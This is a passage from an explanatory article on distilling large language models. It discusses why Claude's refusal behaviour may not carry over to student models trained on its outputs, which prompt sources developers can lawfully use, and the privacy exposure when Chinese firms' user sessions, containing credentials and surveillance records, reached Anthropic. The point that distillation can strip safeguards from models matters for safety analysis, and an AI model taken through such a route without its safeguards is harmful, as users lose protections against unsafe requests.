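Claude's own refusals are different, because a student model could learn them from examples. It would need prompts that lead Claude to refuse, and a campaign aimed at coding and reasoning would contain few of them. A company might also discard refusals as failed answers. If this is why safeguards don't transfer, the two findings are consistent, because answers to almost any hard question include reasoning but only certain requests lead Claude to refuse.

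On this account, a student distilled on unfiltered user traffic might learn more about refusing than one distilled on crafted coding tasks, because real traffic would include unsafe requests, as some of WildChat's messages are. Anthropic doesn't report such a comparison. It observes in its October post that companies have released distilled models without safeguards that match their abilities, but this also depends on what protections each company added afterward.

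### Lawful sources of user prompts

Developers can obtain user prompts without deceiving customers or buying transcripts of uncertain origin, most simply by asking their own users. OpenAI can train on conversations from ChatGPT's consumer plans unless the user opts out, which is why Chatterji and colleagues' sample excludes users who had opted out. In August 2025, Anthropic changed its consumer terms so that it could train on the chats of users who allow it. The change did not apply to business customers. Cursor trains its coding models on live sessions.

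A large developer whose terms permit it can use its own users' prompts to distil its best model into a cheaper one. However, the terms don't show how much the developer relies on those prompts. It might use the chats to find out what people ask, test new models or collect feedback, and still use synthetic prompts for most of its distillation.

Smaller developers can use public collections of user prompts, such as WildChat. *Tulu 3* included user messages from WildChat but devoted far more of its training mixture to prompts aimed at particular skills. It also tested the effect of removing each part of the mixture, so its recipe is better evidence of which prompts help than a company's unexplained decision to save its logs.

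The teacher can be an open model, since many have licences that allow distillation. Feuer and Hegde used dozens of open models to answer WildChat's prompts. According to Xinhua, China's commerce ministry says that some American companies have disclosed distilling a large number of Chinese models. But the public collections of prompts are a few years old, and their users are unusual.

### The privacy cost

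According to Anthropic, the sessions that Chinese companies sent to Claude contained names, email addresses, company data and other sensitive information from hundreds of people, in at least a dozen languages. Many of these people had used the companies' models through routing services that are popular in the United States and Europe. Anthropic thinks the practice is probably inconsistent with privacy laws and the companies' own terms.

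Some requests exposed more than names. An engineer building a system for a large Chinese state-owned company pasted in internal code and working credentials from several major firms, believing that only Kimi would see them. A DeepSeek user's requests included live credentials for a Russian government database. Another Kimi user, probably linked to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance records of one person's movements and asked whether the behaviour was abnormal. The person under surveillance hadn't used a chatbot, so they couldn't have consented through any terms of service.

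China's internet regulator is investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over these allegations, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. Officials visited both companies and questioned executives and staff, according to Sputnik's *媒體：中國調查深度求索與月之暗面數據安全問題* (2026), which retells Western press reports. The government reportedly fears that military, police and company data reached an American firm. Stan (2026) points out in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* that Alibaba's much larger campaign isn't the focus. The investigation therefore appears to concern the leak of users' data more than distillation itself. Chinese authorities are taking the allegation seriously, but their investigation doesn't establish that it is true.

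Sending users' prompts to another company's model can expose their contents to that company, a risk that training in-house avoids. Anthropic could describe these users' requests only because its systems had received them. Permission to train on a conversation doesn't necessarily include permission to share it with a competitor.

In-house training has risks too, because a student model may memorise a password or an address from its training data and repeat it to someone else. A developer can remove names and credentials or replace them with invented ones. But most of the private material is in pasted files, error logs and earlier turns, which are also the parts of a session that are hardest to generate. Removing these parts protects users but leaves short, self-contained questions that a model could have written.

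Yu and colleagues' privacy-protected substitutes worked nearly as well as real user messages, but they replaced only the first message of each conversation. A coding session that includes a company's files would be much harder to imitate without revealing anything about the original.
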